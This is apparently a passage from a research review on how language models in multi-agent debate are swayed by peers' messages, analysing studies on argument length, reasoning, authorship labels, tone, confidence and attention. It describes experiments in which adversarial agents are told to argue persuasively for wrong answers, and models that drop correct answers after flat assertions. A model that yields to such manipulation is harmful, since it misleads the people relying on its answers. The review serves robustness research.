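The control has two weaknesses. The unrelated text was coherent reasoning, and Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that it could have supplied useful arithmetic steps or formatting. That may be why Qwen did best on arithmetic when given this text. They recommend a stricter control with random tokens or shuffled sentences. The prompts were also not fully matched in length. For Qwen on arithmetic, a team's prompts averaged 15,812 tokens per problem in debate, 11,073 with unrelated reasoning and 3,060 when revising alone.

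### More text or more reasons

In Ko and colleagues' experiment, longer arguments also made more points, so the results don't show whether the longest ones persuaded by their length or by the number of points. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' token limits and the word limits in Agarwal and Khanna's debates. Ko and colleagues published an example that gives some support to the idea that the reasons persuaded, from a version of the task in which the reader explained its choice. The scene described a man receiving counselling and a woman who was an experienced therapist and had helped, and the question asked who provided counselling. The adversary spent five sentences arguing that there wasn't enough information. The reader agreed, explaining that the text did not explicitly describe the woman as counselling the man. This explanation addressed the argument and did not mention its length,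 though a model's account of its own choice may leave out what caused it.

Longer arguments and additional reasons don't always make an answer more persuasive. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, ten-sentence arguments did little better than single sentences, and generic endorsement backfired with one of Hao and colleagues' models. Zhao and colleagues' filler results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model that had to reply with one letter without reasoning first. They are therefore better evidence that a length bias can exist than of how large it usually is.

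A more informative experiment would vary length and the number of reasons independently. On the influenza question, a sender could give one reason or five, in a message of 50 or 250 words. If the same single reason persuaded more often in the longer message, length would explain the difference. If five reasons persuaded more often than one at the same length, the difference would come from content, and the reader might be right to respond to the added reasons if they were true.

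The experiment would also need long arguments for correct answers, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ko and colleagues tested. Researchers could test these in Ko and colleagues' set-up by keeping the adversary's argument to one sentence and making one honest peer's argument three paragraphs long.

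## Written reasons, sound and unsound

Most messages between models give reasons as well as an answer. Reading these reasons should improve the receiving model's answers if only sound reasons persuade it. But if any fluent paragraph persuades it, a sender can defend a mistake about as well as a correct answer.

### What reasons add to an answer

Batra and colleagues took messages apart to see which part moves the reader. They used first-round cases in which a reader had given one answer, X, and at least one peer had given another, Y. They showed the reader four versions of the round's message: the peers' full responses, only their final-answer lines, only their reasoning with those lines removed, and no peer responses at all. They then measured the probabilities that the reader assigned to the two answers:

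adoption margin m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

The margin is negative while the reader prefers its own answer and positive once it prefers the peer's. The effect of each version, Δ, is its margin minus the margin with no peer responses. The share carried by reasoning is

Δ(reasoning only) ÷ (Δ(answer only) + Δ(reasoning only)).

For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer lines moved the margin by 0.59 and the reasoning by 1.31, so reasoning's share is 1.31/1.90, or 69%. If a reader initially gave its own answer a probability of 90% and the peer's 10%, these shifts would raise the peer's answer to about 17% with the answer lines and 29% with the reasoning. The full responses, which moved the margin by 1.95, would raise it to 44%. The reader would keep its answer in all three cases, so the share measures how much reasoning contributes to the shift in the margin, not the proportion of switches it causes.

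| Model | Reasoning share, all questions | Reasoning share, moral and policy questions | Sum of the two effects minus effect of full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 70.0% | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 65.8% | −0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60% | 68.4% | +0.43 |

The last column shows whether the effects of the two parts sum to the effect of the full message. For Qwen, they nearly do. The full message had a larger effect than the two parts combined for Llama and a smaller one for Gemma, so the percentages for those two models compare the strength of two separate messages and aren't shares of the full message's effect.

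The comparison probably overstates how much the reasoning itself persuades. Reasoning that works towards an answer usually names it, so deleting the final-answer line doesn't hide the answer. The reasoning is also longer than the answer line, and its length may account for some of the effect, since Zhao and colleagues found that blank padding persuaded nearly as well as real thinking text. These shares also don't separate good reasons from bad ones.

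Hao and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4o do allow a comparison of right and wrong answers. On the questions where the copies disagreed, individual accuracy was 44.5% after they read one another's answers alone and 45.9% after they also read the reasoning. This small net gain combines larger changes in both directions. The rates below adjust for how many peers shared the reader's first answer, and the second row covers only readers with at least one correct peer.

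| Reader's change | Bare answers | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From right to a peer's wrong answer | 24.4% | 32.1% |
| From wrong to a peer's right answer | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Reading the peers' reasoning raised harmful adoption by 7.7 points and beneficial adoption by 7.3. In the 487 cases where a copy kept its answer when shown only the peers' answers but changed it when shown their reasoning, 146 changes corrected a mistake, 166 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The majority vote was no more accurate than when copies reconsidered alone, because reading the peers' reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

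### The same text under another label

Batra and colleagues found that readers don't judge reasons purely on their merits, but also by who they are told wrote them. They swapped the reader's previous response with a disagreeing peer's, keeping the labels in place and the wording of both texts unchanged. Labelling a text as the reader's own moved the margin towards that text's answer by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, where it multiplied the odds of that answer by about 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt shifted the margin by no more than about 0.03, so order can't explain the result.

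All the agents in these debates are copies of one model, so a response is no more likely to be right because a particular copy wrote it. An agent's preference for its "own" reasons therefore has nothing to do with whether they are sound, and it can protect a mistake from a good argument as easily as a correct answer from a bad one. Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar preference in the models they tested, which abandoned more correct answers when told that they had written the opposing argument themselves.

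Some differences between texts can outweigh a label saying who wrote them. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) describes a swap between two models, gpt-20b and llama-70b. Gpt-20b's explanations averaged 23 words, while llama-70b's averaged 7 and often just asserted the answer. Both models preferred gpt-20b's explanations, whether the prompt presented them as the model's own or as a peer's. These explanations were both longer and better supported, so either quality could explain the preference.

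### Correct and incorrect rebuttals

*Challenging the Evaluator* compares correct and incorrect rebuttals. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. The researchers then challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. If the first answer was wrong, they picked a challenger that was right, so every challenge either corrected a mistake or wrongly disputed a right answer. There were roughly equal numbers of each. The challengers had tried to answer the question themselves, whereas the senders in many persuasion experiments have to defend an assigned answer.

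Formal rebuttals contained the challenger's full reasoning, a version with half the sentences cut, or only its answer. The three casual rebuttals imitated a user's remarks. Two named the challenger's answer, and the third briefly objected at the point where the two arguments first diverged. In a separate condition, the model judged the two answers. The table shows how often, on average, the eight models ended on the challenger's answer.

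| Challenge | Incorrect rebuttals accepted | Correct rebuttals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Formal, truncated reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Casual, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual, specific objection | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Casual, "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Judge, both answers with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |

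Adding full reasoning to a formal answer raised acceptance by 34.7 points when the rebuttal was correct and by 28.8 when it was incorrect, so unsound reasons had about five sixths of the effect of sound ones. The odds of accepting a correct rebuttal were about 2.4 times the odds of accepting an incorrect one, both with the reasoning and without it. On that measure, the added reasoning did not make the models better at telling correct rebuttals from incorrect ones.

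The paper calls the difference between the two columns a net gain in accuracy, but this overstates the gain. Only about half of the models' first answers were wrong, so the gain from full reasoning was closer to 11 points than 21. The gain also depends on that even split. If a reader was already right in more than about 60% of its disagreements, accepting rebuttals at these rates would make it less accurate.

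The researchers also conclude that casual feedback can persuade more than a detailed critique. Only one of the three casual challenges, "The answer should be C", supports this. The other two did slightly worse than full reasoning. The formal answer-only version was far weaker, but it is a poor comparison because the researchers asked the model to assess "the following reasoning", supplied none, and told the model to take its prior analysis into account.

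Comparing the two casual challenges that name an answer comes closer to testing tone. Models adopted the challenger's answer 53.8% of the time after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" and 84.5% of the time after "The answer should be C", a gap of nearly 31 points. Neither message gives a reason, but the first asks a question, which invites the model to defend its answer, while a model may take the second as an instruction. The effect also varied between models. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the flat assertion almost every time, whether it was wrong (97.5%) or right (97.8%). DeepSeek-V3 accepted 69.5% of the wrong assertions and 97.2% of the right ones, so it was still using some knowledge of the question.

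To test whether better arguments persuaded more often, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale in 319 of the full-reasoning cases. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the challenged model's original argument when that model gave in, and 2.58 points lower when it held firm. Better rebuttals therefore tended to persuade more often, but the two groups differ by only about half a standard deviation, so many weaker rebuttals must have succeeded. The scorer was also a language model, and fluency may have influenced it too.

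The judge condition confirms the hypothesis that models give in more readily in conversation. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini accepted the same argument less often as judges than as participants. Judging reduced acceptance of incorrect rebuttals by about 14 points and of correct ones by about 11.

All of the conversational rebuttals came as user turns, and developers train chatbots to be helpful to users, so applying these rates to messages between models is an inference. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for it in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They changed the label on another model's message from a teammate's output to "unverified tool output", or removed the label, and found no detectable difference in how often the models reading it gave up correct answers. However, they didn't try labelling the message as a user's, which is the comparison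 needed to test this inference.

### Reasons that don't support the answer

A sharper test of soundness is to keep the reasoning and change the conclusion. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, one model drafts an answer and a second model, the reader, receives both the draft and separate evidence, such as the passages needed to answer the question, so it can check the draft. Readers still gave wrong answers after seeing the draft in 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 cases they could solve from the evidence alone. The researchers examined 82 of these errors and found that the reader had adopted the draft's wrong answer in 77.

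The researchers then reversed the drafts' conclusions but kept the citations and the step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of reader and benchmark they tested, corrupting a correct conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it. In a stricter version, they changed only the final-answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, so the remaining reasoning still led to the old answer. The reader's accuracy changed significantly in four of nine combinations.

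Some models, then, will follow a conclusion that the argument doesn't support. Five combinations showed no significant effect, either because those models detected the mismatch or because the samples were too small to reveal a modest change. Gong and colleagues conclude that the stated conclusion has an effect by itself and that supporting reasoning strengthens that effect.

Reasons do seem to work better when they are about the question, even when they are wrong. Hao and colleagues' plausible but wrong reasoning persuaded all three models more often than their generic endorsement did. The reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer, but length is unlikely to explain the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model on which generic endorsement had backfired.

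### Appeals to credibility, logic and emotion

Ko and colleagues varied the style of wrong arguments while keeping their lengths within about five words of each other. The reader saw answers from five peers, three of which argued for the same wrong option. In separate runs, the researchers told these three to present themselves as trustworthy experts, to support their answer with logic and data, or to stir the reader's emotions with vivid language. They compared the reader's accuracy in each run with its accuracy when no style was added.

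Persuasion had little effect on the 7B version of Qwen2.5, though its accuracy rose slightly on some of the social-bias questions. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B version's accuracy in all four subject groups of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy on the ambiguous social-bias scenes, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on the clear scenes.

Style had less room to lower accuracy on those clear scenes. Three adversaries in the baseline had already reduced the 14B reader's accuracy on the clear gender questions to 40.2%, compared with 93.7% on the ambiguous ones. The reader was presumably hardest to mislead on the questions it still answered correctly.

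The baseline wasn't neutral either, although the researchers describe it that way. Even there, they instructed the adversaries to be persuasive, and in one version they asked for an argument that sounded "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt". The experiment therefore measures how much a particular style adds to an argument already written to persuade, which may be much less than it would add to a plain one.

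Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to social persuasion. But, as in their length experiment, the larger reader faced copies of itself, which may simply have written better arguments. The appeal to logic changes the content too, because the instruction asks for data, facts or references, and the adversaries were free to invent them. A reader swayed by an invented statistic has responded to false evidence, which is different from being swayed by style. Claims of expertise have a similar ambiguity, since a real expert's opinion is worth more. (Batra and colleagues found that describing a peer's track record as strong or poor mattered more to all three of their models than describing the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public.)

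In one published example, three honest peers gave the right answer and two adversaries made emotional appeals for a wrong one. The reader model sided with the adversaries and described their answers as more "compelling". This is weak evidence that emotional appeals usually work, because the question was a clear gender scene, a type on which they had no effect on average.

### Why giving in can be reasonable

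A reader that yields to reasons isn't necessarily gullible, because true claims are usually easier to argue for. Suppose that senders give a plausible, specific argument for 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. Seeing such an argument should then double the reader's odds that the answer is right, even if the reader can't check every step. If an experimenter assigns the sender a wrong answer and tells it to be persuasive, this link between plausibility and truth largely disappears, and the reader usually can't tell. A high persuasion rate in such an experiment may therefore reflect a policy that works well with senders who are trying to be right.

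Results from more natural disagreements partly support this defence. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, for all six kinds of challenge, every model accepted correct rebuttals more often than incorrect ones. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing drafts that contained a correct answer lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

Reasoning can help a reader even when its conclusion is wrong. On one of Gong and colleagues' benchmarks, whose questions require several linked facts, the model Kimi-K2.6 gave a wrong answer in 87 drafts. The reader couldn't solve 69 of these questions alone, and seeing the wrong drafts raised its score on them by 19.1 points. In 86% of the 22 cases where a wrong draft helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. The reader evidently used the intermediate steps without accepting the conclusion, so it was responding to more than fluency.

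On the other 18 questions, which the reader could solve alone, the wrong drafts lowered its score by 22.8 points. This drop is harder to excuse, because an ideal reader can always ignore a message and so should never do worse on average for receiving one. Across all the experiments, drafts changed the accuracy of readers with their own evidence by an average of −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3), so the benefits and the damage roughly cancelled out. Deferring to a plausible argument is sensible for a reader with little evidence, but these readers also deferred when they had enough evidence to tell that the argument was wrong.

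### Separating fluency from content

Attaching reasons to answers they weren't written for tests whether their content matters. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) includes a control that does this by shuffling the models' explanations, which preserves the text and the prompt length. On 295 questions from the ARC benchmark, the models' final answers were correct 88.7% of the time with shuffled explanations and 88.0% with matching ones. The match between reason and answer therefore contributed little to accuracy here. But the models got most of these questions right in every condition, which left little room for improvement, and overall accuracy doesn't show whose answers they adopted.

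To show that fluency persuaded the reader, an experimenter would have to vary it separately from soundness. For example, a sender asked whether 2¹⁰ or 10³ is larger can defend the correct answer, 2¹⁰, with a sound reason ("doubling 1 ten times gives 1,024") or an unsound one ("the number with the larger exponent is always larger"). It can also defend the wrong answer with an equally fluent unsound reason ("the number with the larger base is always larger"). If both defences of the correct answer persuade equally often, soundness doesn't explain the persuasion. Comparing how often the two unsound reasons persuade shows how much the reader's own knowledge of the answer contributes.

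The experimenter would then write a polished and a clumsy version of each reason, with the same steps and about the same length. If the polished version persuades more often, fluency has its own effect. If a polished unsound reason persuades more often than a clumsy sound one, fluency can outweigh soundness. Clumsy wording might also make an argument harder to follow, so the experimenter should first have the reader restate each argument and discard any pair in which it restates only the polished version correctly.

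## What happens in the model that reads the message

When a reader changes its answer, it often writes out reasons for the new one. In the influenza exchange, the reader went over the sender's four points before answering "humans". The reader may have reached its new answer as soon as it finished the message and then written reasons to fit, so the reasons are not necessarily a record of how its answer changed.

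### Stopping the reader before it reasons

Batra and colleagues tested this with responses in which a debating agent had changed its answer. They cut the agent's written reasoning short and added the opening of the final-answer line, so that an option letter had to come next. They compared the most probable letter, the forced answer, with the one the agent had eventually written. If the two match when all the reasoning is removed, the agent was already leaning towards its new answer after reading its peers.

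The researchers ran the same test on the reflection control. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the changed answer before the agent had written any reasoning.

| Model | Debate | Revising alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 |

The gaps were nearly as large on questions where agents changed answers in both conditions, so they don't arise because debate changed answers on different questions. Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns, the reader's reasoning elaborates a choice the reader has already made. That seems right for many turns, but in Llama and Gemma about half of the changed answers did not match, and reasoning may have determined those.

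The test also leaves out readers that first lean towards a peer's answer and then reason their way back, because their final answer is unchanged. Batra and colleagues checked a sample of unchanged answers and found that the forced answer already matched the final one in 97% to 99% of them. Such recoveries can still matter, because unchanged answers can greatly outnumber changed ones. Suppose Qwen keeps 900 answers and changes 100. At its match rates of 99% for unchanged answers and 65% for changed ones, reasoning would bring 9 readers back to their old answer, while 65 would go on to write the new one, so reasoning would undo about one early lean in eight.

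On Qwen, the researchers also inserted text between the peers' messages and the forced answer. Repeating a neutral sentence about working carefully left the gap at 47.3 points, so the result doesn't depend on how many tokens come before the answer. Inserting reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question shrank the gap to 4.6 points. The researchers take this to mean that reasoning-like text on another topic does not preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from the control, solitary revision, where the match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. In debate, the rate fell from 65.4% to 52.6%, so more than half of the changes were still recoverable. Perhaps an agent revising alone repeats its old answer when forced to reply at once, and the irrelevant reasoning disrupts this.

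Models' later explanations are no better a guide to why they changed their answers. Hu and Qu asked models to justify their harmful revisions. After unsigned lines asserting a wrong answer, the models argued about the question itself in 95.0% of justifications, said they had reconsidered in 1.4%, and appealed to other people's opinions in 2.9%, although the prompt had mentioned nobody. (GPT-4o-mini sorted the justifications, in fair agreement with a human who sorted 60 of them.) The models had written no reasoning when they answered, so they could only justify their revisions afterwards.

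### Blocking the message

To trace how a peer's message reaches the answer, Batra and colleagues blocked attention, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones. They stopped every position after the disagreeing peers' messages from attending to those messages, then measured the change in the adoption margin, m (positive when the reader prefers the peer's answer):

share of influence removed = (m with messages − m with block) ÷ (m with messages − m with neutral filler).

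For example, if the margin is 1.0 with the messages, −1.0 with filler in their place and −0.6 with the block, the block has removed 1.6 of the 2.0 that the messages added to the margin, or 80%.

The block removed 80% of the influence in Qwen, 132% in Llama and 117% in Gemma. A share above 100% means that blocking the messages moved the margin further than replacing them with filler. In Llama and Gemma, one position can receive information from another only through attention, so a complete block was almost certain to remove the effect of what the messages said. The Qwen result is more informative because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary that the block can't reach. About a fifth of the peers' influence remained in Qwen after the block.

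Batra and colleagues also blocked only the last position, from which the model predicts its answer. This removed no more than about 20% to 30% of the influence, so most of it must enter at the positions between the messages and the answer, which pass it on. Blocking part of the reader's own previous response increased the peers' influence, by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so the reader's earlier text seems to weaken their influence.

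These experiments show the route a message takes, but they can't separate tone from content, because the block hides the whole message at once.

### Attention to the conclusion

Zhao and colleagues measured how Qwen2.5-7B distributed its attention across the parts of a message when it produced its answer, in two early, two middle and two final layers. In the middle and final layers, the model attended far more to statements of the conclusion than to the explanation. In the final layer of their published case, each conclusion token received an average of 0.63% of the attention, and each explanation token received 0.03%. When they masked the conclusion tokens and left the explanation in place, the sender no longer persuaded the model.

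They infer that confident cues guide the model's decisions more than logic does, and give "makes perfect sense" as an example of a phrase that attracts undue attention. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the figures are averages per token and explanations are usually much longer than conclusions. At those rates, a 20-token conclusion and a 400-token explanation would receive nearly the same share of attention (12.6% and 12%).

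A conclusion also names the answer. A model about to produce a letter can be expected to attend to the letter in the message, however confident the surrounding words are. Masking the conclusion removes the answer along with the confident wording, so the reader may keep its original answer simply because the message no longer shows which option the sender chose. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations that attention is not causal evidence and that masking can remove the text containing the answer label.

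Measuring attention at the point of response may also miss much of the influence, because in Batra and colleagues' models most of it entered at earlier positions. Zhao and colleagues' masking worked best in the first five layers, although the imbalance in attention appeared in the middle and final layers. If Qwen2.5-7B works the same way as the newer models, the attention weights Zhao and colleagues recorded capture only a small part of how the message influences the response.

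A better experiment would mask "makes perfect sense" but not the answer, then compare the effect with that of masking the same number of neutral words. If persuasion fell only when the confident phrase was masked, that phrase would be the likely cause.

A cue can be detectable in a model's activations and still have little effect on its answer, so finding a trace of confident wording there would not show that the wording persuaded the model. Batra and colleagues could tell from Qwen's activations whether the prompt had introduced a peer as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, ranking the two correctly in 85% of comparisons. Yet changing this description moved the adoption margin by only 0.077, while changing the peer's stated track record moved it by 0.560.

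### How sure the reader was beforehand

We might expect a model that is confident in its first answer to resist a message better than one that is guessing. Good evidence shows that models act on their own confidence in at least one setting. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined more often on questions where its confidence had been low in an earlier run without that option.

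To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

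The intervention may have changed more than confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by how strongly the model preferred its best answer to declining, so the difference between the groups could also include a general willingness to decline. Declining also differs from switching answers, because a model that declines has received no new information, while a reader has just read a message that may have changed its confidence.

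Hu and Qu measured how well a model's initial confidence predicts harmful revision, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the chance that the model was initially less confident in a randomly chosen correct answer that it later dropped than in a randomly chosen correct answer that it kept. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The median across their combinations of model and dataset was about 0.62, with some below 0.5 and others near 0.9.

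Even near-certainty gave little protection. Among correct answers to which models had assigned a probability above 99%, unsigned assertions of a wrong answer still overturned between 52% and 70%. The models didn't end up undecided, either. After a harmful revision, they gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, although the option that the lines asserted had started at only 0.06. A system that looks for hesitation would therefore miss most of these errors, both before and after the message. (Hu and Qu add that rescaling the final probabilities never restored the original answer, but this is true by construction, since rescaling cannot change which option ranks first.)

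Hao and colleagues found similarly small differences in GPT-4o in a test without deliberate pressure. Copies that never changed their first answer had stated an average confidence of 97.4 in it. The average was 96.7 for copies that kept their answer when alone but adopted a peer's bare answer, and 96.4 for copies that changed their answer when alone. Confidence varied much more within each group, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points.

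These results are compatible with the findings on declining. A reader's confidence after reading the message may well drive its final choice, and that confidence can be very different from what it was before. Repeating the intervention in Gemma while it reads a peer's wrong answer would test this directly.

Models would not always do better by resisting other agents' answers in proportion to their own confidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence in the second round of debate had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Agents like these would keep many wrong answers if they held on to their high-confidence ones.

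### Attached to an answer, yet quick to drop it

A model's confidence also depends on whether it can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The next prompt gave the answer and accuracy, such as 70%, of another model, which the experimenters had invented. In some conditions they left the first model's original answer in the conversation, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

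Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could, averaged over agreeing, opposing and missing advice. When its first answer was visible and it got no opposing advice, it never changed that answer. Models that can't see their first answer, like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, therefore probably change their answers more easily, whatever the tone of the message.

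The same models also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose a reader gives option b a probability of 80%, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses a. If the two make independent mistakes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of b as

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

If the adviser had also chosen b, the probability would have risen to 90%. Opposing advice should lower the reader's confidence by 17 points, and agreeing advice should raise it by 10. Some asymmetry is correct, but an ideal reader would still keep b in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, a larger difference than Bayes' rule allows.

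The opposing advice contained no argument and no assertive language, only an answer and an accuracy figure, so this overreaction owes nothing to tone.

### What makes a reader harder to persuade

If readers often settle on an answer before they reason, reasoning should protect them only partly. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. On factual questions, turning on the reader's thinking mode lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the message contained only the sender's reply, and by 10.4 points when it also contained the sender's thinking text. For models without a thinking mode, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced persuasion slightly, by less than thinking mode did.

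On questions of opinion, the benefit of thinking was less consistent. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after reading a message, and the researchers calculated how much of the gap to the sender's position each reader had closed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the sender, Hunyuan-7B closed 53% of the gap when thinking and 87% when not, which Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence that thinking increases resistance. With the other three senders, thinking reduced the share closed by only 4, 3 and 0 percentage points.

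Running the forced-answer test on readers in thinking mode would show whether they resist the sender's answer because thinking reverses an early preference for it or because they are less likely to favour it from the start.

Zhao and colleagues also tried prompting the reader to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and then decide from the facts and its own knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as the sender, this lowered the persuasion rate in every reader they tested, including those that had been easy to persuade.

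Prompt differences other than the instruction to check may explain part of that improvement. The ordinary prompt allowed only a single letter, while the checking prompt let the reader reason by writing out an evaluation first. The checking prompt also included a warning that the other participant's answer may be "persuasive but wrong". In this experiment that answer was always wrong, and a reader that ignored every message would have got a perfect score.

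Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the checking prompt can suppress useful changes of answer, which would happen when the sender is right, but they don't report how often. An invented example shows why the frequency matters. Suppose a reader and a sender disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each question. Without the prompt, the reader accepts 30% of the sender's wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. The prompt halves both rates.

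| Reader right at first | Right after reading, ordinary prompt | Right after reading, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 − 18 + 20 = 62 | 60 − 9 + 10 = 61 |
| 80 of 100 | 80 − 24 + 10 = 66 | 80 − 12 + 5 = 73 |

In both rows, the prompt halves harmful revision. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it makes the stronger reader 7 points more accurate and the weaker one 1 point less accurate. A developer considering such a prompt would need to test it with senders about as accurate as those whose messages the reader will receive in practice.

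## How much the cues count against the quality of the evidence

An assertive tone and a sound argument may each make a reader more likely to switch answers. To find out which has more effect, an experimenter has to vary both at once, on the same questions and with the same reader.

### Two ways to compare them

Suppose a sender writes four messages about each question: a sound argument in hedged and in assertive wording, and an unsound argument in the same two wordings. A logistic model describes how the odds of a switch depend on the message:

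log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β_E·E + β_C·C + β_EC·E·C.

P is the probability that the reader switches to the sender's answer. E is +1 for a sound argument and −1 for an unsound one, and C is +1 for assertive wording and −1 for hedged wording. The ratio β_C/β_E compares the effect of wording with that of soundness. The coefficient β_EC is positive if assertive wording helps sound arguments more than unsound ones. The rates below are invented.

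| Wording | Switches after a sound argument | Switches after an unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50% | 20% |
| Assertive | 70% | 40% |

Soundness adds 1.39 to the log-odds for a hedged argument and 1.25 for an assertive one, an average of 1.32. Assertive wording adds 0.85 for a sound argument and 0.98 for an unsound one, an average of 0.91. Assertive wording therefore has about two thirds of the effect of soundness (0.91/1.32 = 0.69).

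That ratio holds only for these messages. A more obvious flaw in the unsound argument would lower it, and a flaw too subtle for the reader to notice would push β_E towards zero and make the ratio meaningless. An experimenter should therefore report both coefficients with their margins of error. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) fits a statistical model of this kind to factuality and compliance under different prompts. It clusters the errors by question because a language model's answers to several versions of one question are not independent.

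Signal-detection theory, the other approach, assumes that a reader switches when the apparent evidence for the sender's answer exceeds a threshold. It separates the reader's ability to tell right senders from wrong ones, d′, from the position of the threshold, c. With the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applied to revision rates,

d′ = z(beneficial rate) − z(harmful rate)

c = −½ × (z(beneficial rate) + z(harmful rate)).

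z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader with a d′ of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means the reader tends to keep its own answer, and a negative c means it tends to switch.

Suppose the sound arguments in the example all supported correct answers and went to readers who had been wrong, while the unsound ones supported wrong answers and went to readers who had been right. Hedged messages then have a beneficial revision rate of 50% and a harmful revision rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. For assertive messages, the rates are 70% and 40%, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of −0.14. The assertive tone makes the reader much more likely to switch but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because both rates rise by 20 points, the tone improves accuracy only if the reader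 is wrong in more than half of its disagreements with the sender.

The two rates come from questions of different difficulty, since the reader's first answer is more often wrong on hard questions. A reader with a low d′ may be unable to follow corrections on the harder questions. This matters less in a comparison of hedged and assertive messages on the same questions, because the difference in difficulty affects both kinds of message.

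### Unanimous peers

Qu and colleagues compared harmful with beneficial revision in four small models that read the answers of six simulated peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the correct answer, beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. The researchers conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, and that the harmful effect is five times larger.

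The "five times" figure compares an odds ratio of 28.5 for harmful revision with one of 5.2 for beneficial revision. In log-odds, the scale of the logistic model, the effects are 3.35 and 1.65, so the harmful one is about twice as large. The baseline also favours a larger harmful effect. Its mixed peers already give the correct answer three votes, so unanimous correct peers add only three more, while unanimous wrong peers raise a wrong option from at most one vote to six. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed peers had already corrected 55.6% of wrong answers but overturned only 4.1% of right ones, so beneficial revision had much less room to rise than harmful revision.

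The baseline problem does not affect the rates under unanimous peers. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published rates using the formulas above.

| Reader | Beneficial revision, all peers correct | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | 0.40 | −1.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | −0.54 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | −0.74 | 1.27 |
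| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| All four | 51.5% | 62.9% | −0.29 | −0.18 |

Qwen accepts nearly any unanimous answer and Gemma hardly any, yet neither is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The negative d′ values don't mean that the models prefer falsehoods, because random changes can also produce them. A random change from a right answer always does harm, while one from a wrong answer helps only if it lands on the correct option. Mistral and Llama changed many answers even when no peer offered one, which would lower their d′.

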